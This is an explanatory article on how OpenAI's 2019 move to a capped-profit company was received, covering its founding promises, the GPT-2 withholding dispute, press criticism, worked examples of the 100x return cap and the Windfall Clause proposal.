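# How OpenAI's 2019 move to a capped-profit company was received, and which criticisms proved right

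## What OpenAI had promised, and what it announced in March 2019

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of engineers and researchers founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015. On 11 March 2019 it announced that most of its staff now worked for a new company, OpenAI LP, which could take money from investors and pay them a return up to a fixed limit. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company. The board of the original charity, now called OpenAI Nonprofit, controlled the new company. Some journalists, AI researchers and online commentators objected that OpenAI had given up its mission, that a limit of one hundred times an investment was hardly a limit, or that secrecy would follow. Others thought the change was sensible, or at least unavoidable.

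OpenAI reorganised again in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must legally consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The critics of 2019 based their arguments on older, mostly written promises.

### The founding promises

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief technology officer and research director, wrote its launch statement of 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprints the statement in full for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Their stated goal was to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit everyone, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They argued that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate on doing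 good, and that a nonprofit could build value for everyone instead of for shareholders. They also said OpenAI would strongly encourage its staff to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

Altman, Musk, Brockman, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and a few others had committed a total of $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

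The statement was less absolute than many people later remembered. The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which made distribution conditional on safety. They also said they would encourage researchers to publish, but did not commit to publishing everything.

The legal papers also mix firm and soft wording. OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware three days before the launch, and a copy accompanies the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's attorney general. Under the certificate, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves much to the directors' judgment. The clauses about money are much stricter. The charity does not exist for anyone's private gain, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose, and if it closes, any assets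 left after paying its debts must go to another charity or to a government.

OpenAI was more direct in its 2016 application to the tax authorities for tax-exempt status. It wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations, and intended to make its research freely available to the public. The Associated Press obtained the application from OpenAI in 2024 and reported on it in *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, which ABC News published. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer for nonprofits whom the reporters consulted, saw nothing improper in the plans changing later, provided that OpenAI told the tax authorities in its yearly returns, which he said it had done.

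### How the wording loosened before 2019

OpenAI qualified its openness well before it had any investors. On a mission page that was up by March 2017, it still promised not to "keep information private for private benefit", but said in the same sentence that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". The date comes from a footnote in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which explains why the grantmaker was giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at launch on distributing AI broadly, because it thought institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secure. It took the new wording as a sign that OpenAI had come closer to that view. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant.

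OpenAI next dropped its assumption about money. In a February 2018 post that welcomed new donors and reported Musk's departure from the board, OpenAI (2018) said that its next phase would involve spending more on people and on "compute", the processing power needed to train AI systems. It also promised to set out its principles in the coming months, and it published them later that year as the OpenAI Charter.

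In the Charter OpenAI restated its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Four commitments matter for the later dispute:

- OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need substantial resources, and would act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.
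- If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start helping. This is the merge-and-assist clause. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.
- OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI itself, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.
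- It published most of its research for now, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had already said that it would need much more money and might publish less, the two things that caused anger in 2019. The Charter did not mention investors or profit.

It is now uncertain whether the merge-and-assist clause still stands. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, published a newer list without it, and wrote only that OpenAI might at times need to work with governments and other AGI developers on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reported this as the end of the promise to step aside. However, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 and still included the clause.

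OpenAI also changed the mission statement that a nonprofit must include in its tax return every year. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the return for 2016 included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", which OpenAI dropped from the return for 2018. It kept the phrase about being unconstrained by financial return through its filing for 2023, more than four years after it began taking investors' money. Returns are filed after the year ends, so critics in March 2019 had probably not seen the 2018 wording.

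### GPT-2 and the mood of February 2019

On 14 February 2019, twenty-five days before it announced the new company, OpenAI first acted on the Charter's sentence about publishing. It had trained a language model, GPT-2, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue an opening passage in coherent prose for a page or more, although it usually took a few tries to get a good sample.

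OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withhold the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and change it without its maker. A developer that keeps the weights to itself can still sell access to the model over the internet, through an interface called an API. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news and spam and to impersonate others. It quoted its Charter in support, called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

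The next day Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the response among academic language researchers as largely negative. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to generate hype. Howard, who had helped develop some of the underlying methods, thought the first complaint missed the point, since every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He was undecided on whether OpenAI should release the model. He estimated that another group could train its own copy in a month for about $50,000 in rented processors, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, so secrecy would give people a couple of months to prepare. Withholding the model would not stop a foreign government with a propaganda budget, but it would shut out small organisations that might build defences.

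Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that publicity protects people better than suppression, because tools for deception lose most of their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI, and that 2019 would be the year the field turned from open to closed. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, in the same magazine, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model on the grounds that faked text had never been so easy to produce and people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

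OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model later in 2019, and in 2026 Altman called the original worry "misplaced". But the quarrel over GPT-2 was still fresh when OpenAI announced OpenAI LP in March 2019. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote down his impressions the next day but held them back for more than a year because so many people were shouting. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, thought the attacks on the company were largely an extension of the attacks over GPT-2. People who already suspected OpenAI of trading its research reputation for publicity saw the company as the next step, a way to turn goodwill into money for hardware. He thought they understood OpenAI's argument but doubted that OpenAI believed it.

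### The announcement of 11 March 2019

OpenAI (2019) justified the change by saying it would "need to invest billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, in attracting and keeping talented people, and in building AI supercomputers. It said it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much money and still serve its mission. Sutskever, by then chief scientist, wrote on Reddit that nobody could stay at the cutting edge of research without massively increasing spending on compute. TechCrunch, which quoted him that day, pointed out that AI had been expensive in 2015 too, though perhaps less so.

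The solution was a limited partnership, in which a general partner is in charge and limited partners contribute money or work in exchange for a share of the returns. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP, and the investors and employees were the limited partners.

OpenAI LP employed about 100 people, who worked on AI capabilities, safety and policy. OpenAI Nonprofit governed OpenAI LP and kept its educational programmes and some policy initiatives. The company also took the name "OpenAI", so from then on a statement by "OpenAI" normally came from the company.

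The first investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who also sat on the board. OpenAI would negotiate a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the investment, so $10 million could earn as much as $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to OpenAI Nonprofit. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

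Several rules were meant to put the mission before profit. Investors and employees signed agreements stating, in a large purple box, that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes at one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts.

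All of this depended on who the directors were. TechCrunch and Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) listed the same eight: the employees Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and the outsiders Hoffman, Karnofsky, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Sue Yoon. The announcement now on OpenAI's website lists Shivon Zilis instead of Yoon, but the reports from 2019 are more reliable. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, found that the charity's tax returns list Yoon in 2018 and 2019, and first list Zilis in 2020.

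Under the bylaws OpenAI filed in California in 2017, the directors were also the charity's only members. They elected and removed one another, and only they could amend the bylaws. The bylaws allowed at most seven directors, so the board had presumably amended them by the time it had eight. Control by the nonprofit therefore meant control by a small group that chose its own successors, with state charity regulators and the tax authorities as the main outside check.

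### The statements that could be checked later

Much of the announcement described OpenAI's intentions, which outsiders could not test in 2019. A few statements were specific enough that later events could confirm or contradict them, though OpenAI worded some more firmly than others.

- Later investors would get a lower multiple than 100. OpenAI "expected" this as it made further progress, and gave no figure or date.
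- OpenAI would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". The sentence begins with "Today". OpenAI hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI.
- The board of OpenAI Nonprofit controlled the company. OpenAI stated this without qualification and wrote it into the partnership's papers, which makes it the firmest of the commitments.
- OpenAI was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, to avoid a race that would squeeze out safety work, even if investors then received little or nothing.

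OpenAI hoped that the whole structure would last until its mission was complete, but it said that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". Only the commitment to the mission was meant to be permanent. So a later change to the cap would not by itself break anything OpenAI had written in March 2019, and a critic would have to show that the change had damaged the mission.

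## The first week: the charge that the mission had been abandoned

Most of the critical coverage in the week after 11 March complained that OpenAI now had investors, although its founders had set it up so that it would not have to please any. Futurism's *The AI Nonprofit Elon Musk Founded and Quit Is Now For-Profit* put this most directly. OpenAI had originally argued that it could focus on humanitarian technology because it was not seeking profits. Now, Futurism wrote, it might feel pressure to earn money for investors "rather than stick solely to its stated mission".

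TechCrunch made the same point on the day of the announcement. OpenAI had said in 2015 that it wanted to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but TechCrunch wrote that its decisions would now be "very much informed by that need". The article asked how that differed from the "megacorps" with which OpenAI had contrasted itself. It accepted that a charity could hardly outspend the largest technology companies in a field where success depends partly on budget, and it expected OpenAI to keep producing important papers. But it said readers would now be "much more justified in attributing a profit motive to it".

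Vice was harsher, writing that OpenAI now existed "in part to enrich venture capitalist investors", and that this was no surprise given the careers of Altman, Musk, Thiel and other early backers. It concluded that "we've never been able to rely on venture capitalists to better humanity". This argument is weak because the same people had funded the nonprofit in 2015, so their careers cannot explain why OpenAI would behave worse in 2019.

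Vice also doubted the technology, citing experts who considered AGI a myth. It wrote that OpenAI had made no "paradigm-shifting breakthroughs" and that hype about AI would probably help the company financially. It did not mention GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

In Nonprofit Quarterly, a magazine for people who run charities, Ruth McCambridge noted that some of the directors could hold a financial interest in the new company, and jokingly suggested calling this "partial inurement". Inurement is the term in American tax law for a charity's earnings going to insiders, such as its directors or founders. The law forbids a tax-exempt charity to allow any inurement, even a partial amount.

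McCambridge did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. A charity may control a taxable business, and investors and staff were to draw their returns from OpenAI LP, not from the charity's own funds. There would be a problem if the charity had given insiders too good a deal, but that depends on the exact terms, few of which OpenAI had published. Still, she had noticed that three of the eight directors worked for the company and that the charitable foundation of a fourth, Reid Hoffman, had invested in it. The technology press mostly passed over these ties, and OpenAI did not say which directors held stakes.

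Other writers were less troubled. Tech Brew's 14 March newsletter item, *OpenAI, You've Changed*, reported the worry about the mission without endorsing it and summed up the lesson as the need for "investors, not just donors". Tech Brew thought the real reason for the change was obvious: OpenAI faced much bigger competitors in Silicon Valley and rising ones in China, and philanthropy "only goes so far". A few days later, Xie and Tian (2019), writing in the AI news site Synced's *Biweekly Review*, called the move "something of a surprise to the AI community". They too thought a nonprofit would find it extremely difficult to work in AI without strong financial support.

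The reaction on forums is harder to judge. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, the announcement received 269 points, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a tally of posts about the company. Each point is one reader's vote for the link, so the total measures interest rather than approval. The GPT-2 announcement had received 426 points a month earlier, and the news of Microsoft's investment received 1,119 in July. On LessWrong, a forum whose members had long discussed the dangers of AGI, a post called *[Link] OpenAI LP* received no comments, though members may have discussed the change elsewhere.

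Changelog's *OpenAI creates a "capped-profit" to help build artificial general intelligence*, a short item for software developers, reported that the change made total sense to some people. It said others objected that OpenAI was presenting money as the only barrier to AGI, or was writing as if it would develop AGI in isolation.

### What the coverage got wrong

Several outlets wrongly reported that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. TechCrunch called it "the former nonprofit", Nonprofit Quarterly wrote that it had decided to "cease being a nonprofit", and Futurism wrote that it was "now legally a for-profit company". OpenAI had created a new company, but the original charity kept its tax-exempt status and controlled the company through its board. The charity went on filing a nonprofit's tax returns for years, and Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) still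 described a nonprofit in control of the company.

OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion, because it had given its own name to the new company. "OpenAI is now for-profit" was a fair description of that company, but most readers would have understood it to mean that the charity was gone.

Tech Brew made a different mistake when it reported that OpenAI was spinning off the nonprofit "into a smaller division". The nonprofit did have far fewer staff afterwards, but it controlled the company and was not a division of it. Nonprofit Quarterly also reported that OpenAI wanted the money partly for "massive signing bonuses". OpenAI's announcement mentioned no signing bonuses. It offered employees "startup-like equity", a share in the company's future returns.

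On the first day, VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* opened by accurately reporting that the nonprofit's board would control the new company. But it also said the nonprofit had started with $1 billion in donations, and Vice called the same sum seed funding. The founders had announced only pledges of $1 billion.

The mistake about the charity weakens the complaint. If the nonprofit had really dissolved, nobody inside OpenAI would have had a legal duty to put the mission first, and the critics would have needed no further argument. Because the nonprofit survived and kept control, the critics had to show that it would fail to use that control.

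### Irpan's two camps

Alex Irpan's essay of 12 March, published in 2020, is the most careful description of the quarrel. He wrote that reactions ranged from "yeah makes sense" to "wow WTF this is bullshit", and that his own was closer to a long, reluctant "okay".

According to Irpan, the angry camp felt betrayed because its members had valued OpenAI for standing outside the incentives of ordinary companies. There were already plenty of AI startups and few nonprofits, they argued, and now there was one fewer nonprofit. If being a nonprofit was a core principle, they asked, what separated OpenAI from any other startup trying to make quick money?

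The people who accepted the move were mostly those who took AGI seriously as a near-term possibility. Irpan put the threshold for "serious" at about a 5% chance. They saw the company as a necessary evil because they thought OpenAI needed a great deal of money to have a credible chance of building AGI, and needed that chance to have a say when governments made policy.

So people's views of the new company depended heavily on what they already believed about AGI. Irpan thought OpenAI's conduct was consistent with a sincere belief that AGI could come soon, from large amounts of computing and a few more insights. He argued that this belief was to be expected inside OpenAI, because a laboratory founded to make AGI go well attracts people who think AGI is near. Their decisions reflect that view, which attracts more people who share it and puts off those who don't. He called this a weak but real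 feedback loop. His own estimate had been a 10% chance of AGI by 2045, and by the time he published he had moved that date to 2035.

Irpan's main point was that the two camps misunderstood each other. OpenAI's defenders assumed that critics had not understood the case for AGI, and wrote blog posts to explain it. The critics had understood it, but in Irpan's words, "they don't think OpenAI believes their own argument", and they took the talk of AGI as a front for staying solvent. Neither camp could imagine that the other was sincere, whether in expecting AGI soon or in ruling it out for fifty years.

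He did not think the suspicion was foolish. People who had long worked in machine learning had presumably watched many companies mislead investors about what they could do, and OpenAI did not look very different from the outside. The row over GPT-2 had increased the suspicion, even among critics who admitted that OpenAI did good research.

The press coverage partly supports Irpan. TechCrunch compared the promise of returns from AGI to selling real estate on Mars, and wrote that whether the promise came from "confidence workers, or merely confident ones" was a matter of opinion. It also said that AGI was nowhere near, and Tech Brew reported that experts thought it decades away at best. Anyone who believed this would naturally look for another reason OpenAI wanted billions of dollars.

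But his diagnosis does not address Futurism's complaint. Even if everyone at OpenAI sincerely believed the claims about AGI and made the change for that reason, investors could later press the company to earn money.

### How far the argument holds

Critics argued that OpenAI had been valuable as a nonprofit because nobody could demand a financial return from it. Now that some people could expect one, the critics thought OpenAI would eventually make the decisions those people wanted.

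The opening claim came from OpenAI's own launch statement, and TechCrunch was right that the wording left little room for interpretation. It is less clear that freedom from investors was the whole of OpenAI's value. Donors also have influence. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, for example, had come with a board seat for its executive director. But donors exert a different kind of pressure than investors because they cannot ask for their money back with a profit.

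The critics and OpenAI also disagreed about what the nonprofit was for, and neither side had evidence that could settle the question. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI had argued that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence over how AGI turned out. Someone who accepted this had reason to think that an independent nonprofit that couldn't afford enough computing power would fail at its purpose. Someone who wanted an independent institute that published its work, whether or not it built the largest models, had no reason to accept OpenAI's argument.

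Critics were right that OpenAI now had investors. They could have gone further, because employees were to receive stakes too, and employees have more direct influence than outside investors over what to build, when to release it and how much time to spend on safety. The voting rule for directors and the notice that staff signed about the Charter covered employees to some extent, but neither could govern the everyday decisions of a hundred people.

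The weakest part of the argument in March 2019 was the prediction that investors would get their way. They had no votes on the nonprofit's board, and Futurism was careful to write only that OpenAI "may" find itself under pressure. It was also unclear which way investors would push. They might want products to sell and hurry safety work to get them, or they might equally draw effort away from AGI and towards modest, useful services, which a person afraid of AGI could have welcomed.

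However, investors could influence OpenAI without votes, because it had said it would need billions of dollars in the years ahead and they could refuse to invest. Later events fit this account better than the idea of investors giving orders. The nonprofit's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, so its control was more than a formality, but as Axios noted, he was gone only briefly. According to *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit*, investors reportedly then began to demand that OpenAI shed its "quasi-nonprofit status". A former employee quoted there found this wild, because the whole point of the original plan had been to put guardrails on the profit motive.

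OpenAI's lawyers later described the same pressure. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* quotes their statement that "many potential investors in OpenAI's recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of how nonprofit control worked. The lawyers were defending a new structure, so they had a reason to stress the old one's drawbacks, and Bloomberg had earlier reported that one of the rounds was oversubscribed. Even so, the critics of 2019 had identified a real source of pressure, though they had not shown that the board would give in to it.

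The critics also tended to treat investors as the only danger. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy*, an essay drafted in December 2021 and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum after ChatGPT came out, described a danger from OpenAI's own leaders. If OpenAI built AGI and earned enormous profits, everything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The essay argued that this in practice meant Altman, OpenAI's senior leadership and perhaps the board, which would be "a massive power gain for a small subset of people". It added that profits from an AGI built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would at least reach all of Google's shareholders.

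Hardly anyone asked in the first week what the nonprofit would do with returns above the cap. TechCrunch reported that it would spend them on educational programmes and advocacy, which seems a modest use for what OpenAI hoped would be one of the largest fortunes in history.

### What OpenAI's people replied

Ilya Sutskever wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without massively increasing its spending on computing, which answered the people who saw no need for the money. He similarly told Bloomberg, according to Xie and Tian's summary of the interview, that the change had more to do with buying vast computing power than with paying researchers high salaries. This partly answered the suspicion that the staff were enriching themselves, although they were in fact getting equity.

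Sutskever's comment also fairly answered the objection Changelog reported, about money being the only barrier to AGI. He had claimed that OpenAI could not succeed without more computing, not that computing would be enough. OpenAI's announcement likewise mentioned "algorithmic innovations" alongside computational power. But his comment did not address the main complaint, because critics could agree that OpenAI needed billions and still ask what its investors would want in return.

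Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, wrote in an email to TechCrunch that Sutskever and Brockman would lead research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management", and that because they had all worked together for a while, "this isn't much of a shift internally". His reassurance addressed the fear that a well-known startup investor had taken over a research laboratory, but it made the chief executive's job sound oddly small.

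Clark added that OpenAI had been "talking to everyone involved for more than a year about this". Irpan, writing from outside OpenAI, saw some support for this in tweets from current and former employees about long internal discussions. Those who spoke were cautiously in favour of the change, though he noted the obvious bias in who chose to speak. But Clark's remark also implied that the discussions had begun by March 2018, before OpenAI published its Charter. Readers of the Charter learned that OpenAI would need "substantial resources", but not that it was already discussing a structure to raise them.

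The longest reply was *The OpenAI Mission*, an essay Brockman and Sutskever published on the day of the announcement. They thought AGI had become worth taking seriously because, after sixty years in which progress had repeatedly stalled, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) had improved steadily since 2012 across many kinds of task. They admitted that it was hard to know how far away AGI was and that their predictions could be wrong in many ways. One benefit they imagined was a network of computerised doctors, cheap and open to everyone, with more clinical experience than any human could gather.

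The essay is useful evidence on the question Irpan raised because two of the people in charge stated their beliefs under their own names, though it could not have persuaded anyone who already thought they were pretending. Their only comment on investors was that the new structure would help "to raise more capital", and they said nothing about how the nonprofit would resist pressure from those investors.

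The omission is strange because their own description of the risk was so close to the critics'. Brockman and Sutskever compared AGI to "a hyper-effective company". They wrote that companies can do enormous good but cause damage "if not properly checked", and gave the examples of loggers who cut down rainforests and cigarette makers who get children smoking. They concluded that people must deal with AGI's dangers before building it, but did not apply this lesson to the company they had announced that day.

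An OpenAI employee also replied on Hacker News, defending the terms offered to investors. *Thoughts on the OpenAI Strategy* quotes the employee as writing that a successful OpenAI would create "orders of magnitude more value than any existing company". This would have sounded like a sales pitch to readers who doubted that AGI was possible, and would hardly have comforted those who feared concentrated power.

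The announcement covered safeguards more fully than any of these replies, but it did not resolve Irpan's greatest worry on the critics' behalf, which was that OpenAI, having moved once from nonprofit to capped profit, might make "further slides to for-profitness". One risk was that directors who held stakes could use their wealth to take over the board's decisions, though OpenAI had a rule against that, at least on paper. Another was that the limit of 100 times an investment could become 1,000. OpenAI had kept the right to change its structure, so protection against that depended on the directors' judgment and whatever state regulators chose to enforce. Irpan also worried about a culture that "bleeds organically" until the organisation has become something it should not be, which no rule would catch.

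He was willing to wait and see, partly because he pictured two outcomes. If AGI came soon, OpenAI would have needed the money, and he trusted a company that already had a safety team. If it did not, some venture capitalists would lose their investments and some interesting research would get done. He left out the possibility that OpenAI would earn a great deal from ordinary products before it built AGI, as it began to do with ChatGPT. Investors would then have profits to collect, and the size of the cap would matter.

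## The argument over the 100x cap

Under the 100x cap, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the limit took effect. TechCrunch said this was why some people thought the new company was "limited" in name only. It suggested that a cap of 10x or 20x might have achieved many of the same goals. That would still have allowed huge returns without making near-term profits look unlimited in practice. But TechCrunch also saw 100x as "a carrot" for those willing to take the extra risk of investing first, since OpenAI planned to offer later investors less.

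Vice's *OpenAI's Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* was more sarcastic, calling the limits "extremely modest financial 'caps'". It did not suggest a better number.

Critics argued that the cap was cosmetic because a limit so high would leave investors wanting the same things from OpenAI as from any other company they partly owned.

### When the limit would take effect

OpenAI's announcement did not say what share of future payouts the first investors had bought, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million and gets 1% of everything the company pays out. The cap limits the investor's income to 100 times the investment, or $1 billion, which the investor reaches when the company has paid out $100 billion in total.

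If an investor puts in an amount *I* for a share *s* of payouts, a 100x cap takes effect once total payouts reach 100 × *I* / *s*. Here *I* / *s* is the company's valuation in the deal, which is $1 billion in the example. The cap therefore begins to matter only after the company has paid out 100 times that valuation.

The table compares this investor with an ordinary shareholder who also owns 1% and with an investor capped at 10x, the lower of TechCrunch's two alternatives.

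| Total paid out by the company | Ordinary 1% shareholder | 1% investor with a 100x cap | 1% investor with a 10x cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |

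Until the company has paid out $100 billion, the investor with the 100x cap and the ordinary shareholder each receive $1 of every $100 it pays out, so they have the same reason to want higher prices, earlier products or lower spending on safety. The critics were right about this range, which covers almost anything a normal business could hope to earn. Above $100 billion, the investor with the cap gains nothing from further profits.

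The cap could still affect what an investor wants earlier, when the company is choosing between risks. Suppose one plan is certain to pay out $100 billion, while another has a 1% chance of paying out $50 trillion and otherwise pays nothing. The ordinary shareholder gets $1 billion from the safe plan and an average of $5 billion from the gamble. The investor with the 100x cap also gets $1 billion from the safe plan, but an average of only $10 million from the gamble. The cap therefore gives investors less reason to push for a reckless bet on AGI, though it does nothing to reduce everyday commercial pressure.

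The threshold would rise if OpenAI later sold new stakes. If the investor's share fell from 1% to 0.5%, the company would have to pay out $200 billion before the cap took effect. Because every investor has a separate limit, the total that investors could collect also grows with the amount raised. By October, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) was calling $1 billion "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI would need. If OpenAI raised $10 billion, its investors could collect $1 trillion at 100x, or $100 billion at 10x, by the time they all reached their limits.

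The nonprofit had more to gain or lose from the caps for later investors than from the 100x cap for the first investors. Readers could easily think that 100x applied to everyone. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a later forum post, corrected that mistake.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI called the 100x limit "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It defended the limit mainly by predicting that, if it succeeded, it would create far more value than it owed to investors and staff.

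In a spring 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Greg Brockman said that if OpenAI built AGI, the cap would be "a small fraction of the value we create". Investors and employees would receive about what they might get from "a pretty successful startup", and that was the case OpenAI was "optimizing for". He thought that too little happens in nonprofits and in some ways too much happens in for-profit companies, so OpenAI was choosing something in between.

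The argument is strong if one accepts its premise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that investors and employees together receive the first $100 billion the company pays out, and the nonprofit receives everything after that. The nonprofit would then get 90% of a $1 trillion total payout and 99% of a $10 trillion one.

If every cap were cut to a tenth, in line with TechCrunch's 10x, the nonprofit's share of the $10 trillion that OpenAI was planning for would rise only from 99% to 99.9%. But if the company paid out $50 billion, an outcome it was not planning for, the nonprofit's share would rise from nothing to 80%.

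OpenAI also had a reason not to set the cap at 10x. Suppose an investor expected OpenAI either to build AGI or to fail completely. With a 100x cap, the investor would break even on average if the chance of success were 1%. The chance would have to be 5% with a 20x cap and 10% with a 10x cap. This calculation ignores the years of waiting, which make the terms less generous than they sound. A hundredfold return after 20 years is about 26% a year, and a tenfold return is about 12%. Few people in 2019 would have put OpenAI's chance of building AGI at 10%, so a 10x cap might well have put off the investors OpenAI needed.

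Technology investors had also seen returns of 100x before. Irpan compared the cap to the return from investing early in "a really good startup", though not in one of the few extraordinary ones. Facebook was one of the extraordinary ones. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) mentions, in making a legal point about executive pay, that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg the right in 2005 to buy shares at six cents each. When he used some of those rights in 2012, a share was worth $34.03, more than 560 times as much. A 100x cap would have taken effect long before the shares reached that price, even though Facebook had not built AGI.

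Brockman's answer was weaker on who would own the rest. He told Fridman that all of the value would be "owned by the world", and in the same sentence that the nonprofit would hold the legal title. These are different, because the public would benefit only if the nonprofit's directors spent the money well, which the cap could not ensure.

OpenAI's language also became firmer within a few months. In March it qualified its forecast with "if we are successful". In July, when it took Microsoft's investment under a cap it would not disclose, Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI said AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. Both statements depended on OpenAI building AGI at all, which the critics doubted.

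### A disagreement about odds

The critics understood the sums. TechCrunch quoted OpenAI's argument but, like Vice, doubted that anyone was close to AGI. Vice also found it unclear how OpenAI's technology would earn enough to provide the promised returns, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint about the caps. If OpenAI could not earn much, its investors would not get rich, whatever the size of their cap.

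The dispute over the cap makes more sense as a disagreement about which outcomes were likely. Suppose the same invented company, whose investors and employees can receive at most $100 billion in total, has only two possible futures. It either sells useful software and pays out $10 billion, or builds AGI and pays out $10 trillion. A critic who rules out AGI expects the nonprofit to get nothing, and would find the word "capped" misleading. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance expects the nonprofit to get about $495 billion on average, and the investors and employees about $14.5 billion.

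Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of AGI would raise the nonprofit's expected return to about $9.9 billion, close to the $10.1 billion expected for investors and employees. A defender could therefore justify the cap without thinking that AGI was likely. But the nonprofit would still get nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a critic could reasonably judge the structure by that almost certain outcome.

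Irpan's threshold for taking near-term AGI seriously was a 5% chance that anyone would build it. OpenAI's own chance was presumably lower, so someone who put the overall chance at 5% could think AGI worth preparing for and still find a 20x return too low to justify investing.

OpenAI's reply was weakest for outcomes between these two, in which the company earned tens of billions of dollars from products without building AGI. Investors would then do extremely well, and the nonprofit might get little or nothing. OpenAI could say it was not aiming for this, but its cap gave the public no protection in that case, while a lower one would have given some.

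### The Windfall Clause

Some researchers treated the cap as a useful example. In early 2020 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group at Oxford, published *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. The promise would apply to profits of roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The report lists OpenAI's capped-profit structure among its precedents, along with Google's 2004 promise of about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and the food company Newman's Own, which gives all its profits to charity. The shorter 2019 conference paper of the same name did not mention the cap.

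The report was not an independent endorsement, because OpenAI was one of its funders and it listed an OpenAI email address for its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe. Future of Life Institute's *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* introduced him as an OpenAI policy researcher who was also affiliated with the Oxford centre. The report's very short passage on OpenAI repeats the company's explanation that the structure would raise capital while preserving the mission, and does not discuss whether 100x was a sensible number.

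Still, the proposal is a useful standard for judging the cap, because its rates were far gentler on shareholders. In the version that O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2019, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything higher. In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion, has to give away about $488 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profits.

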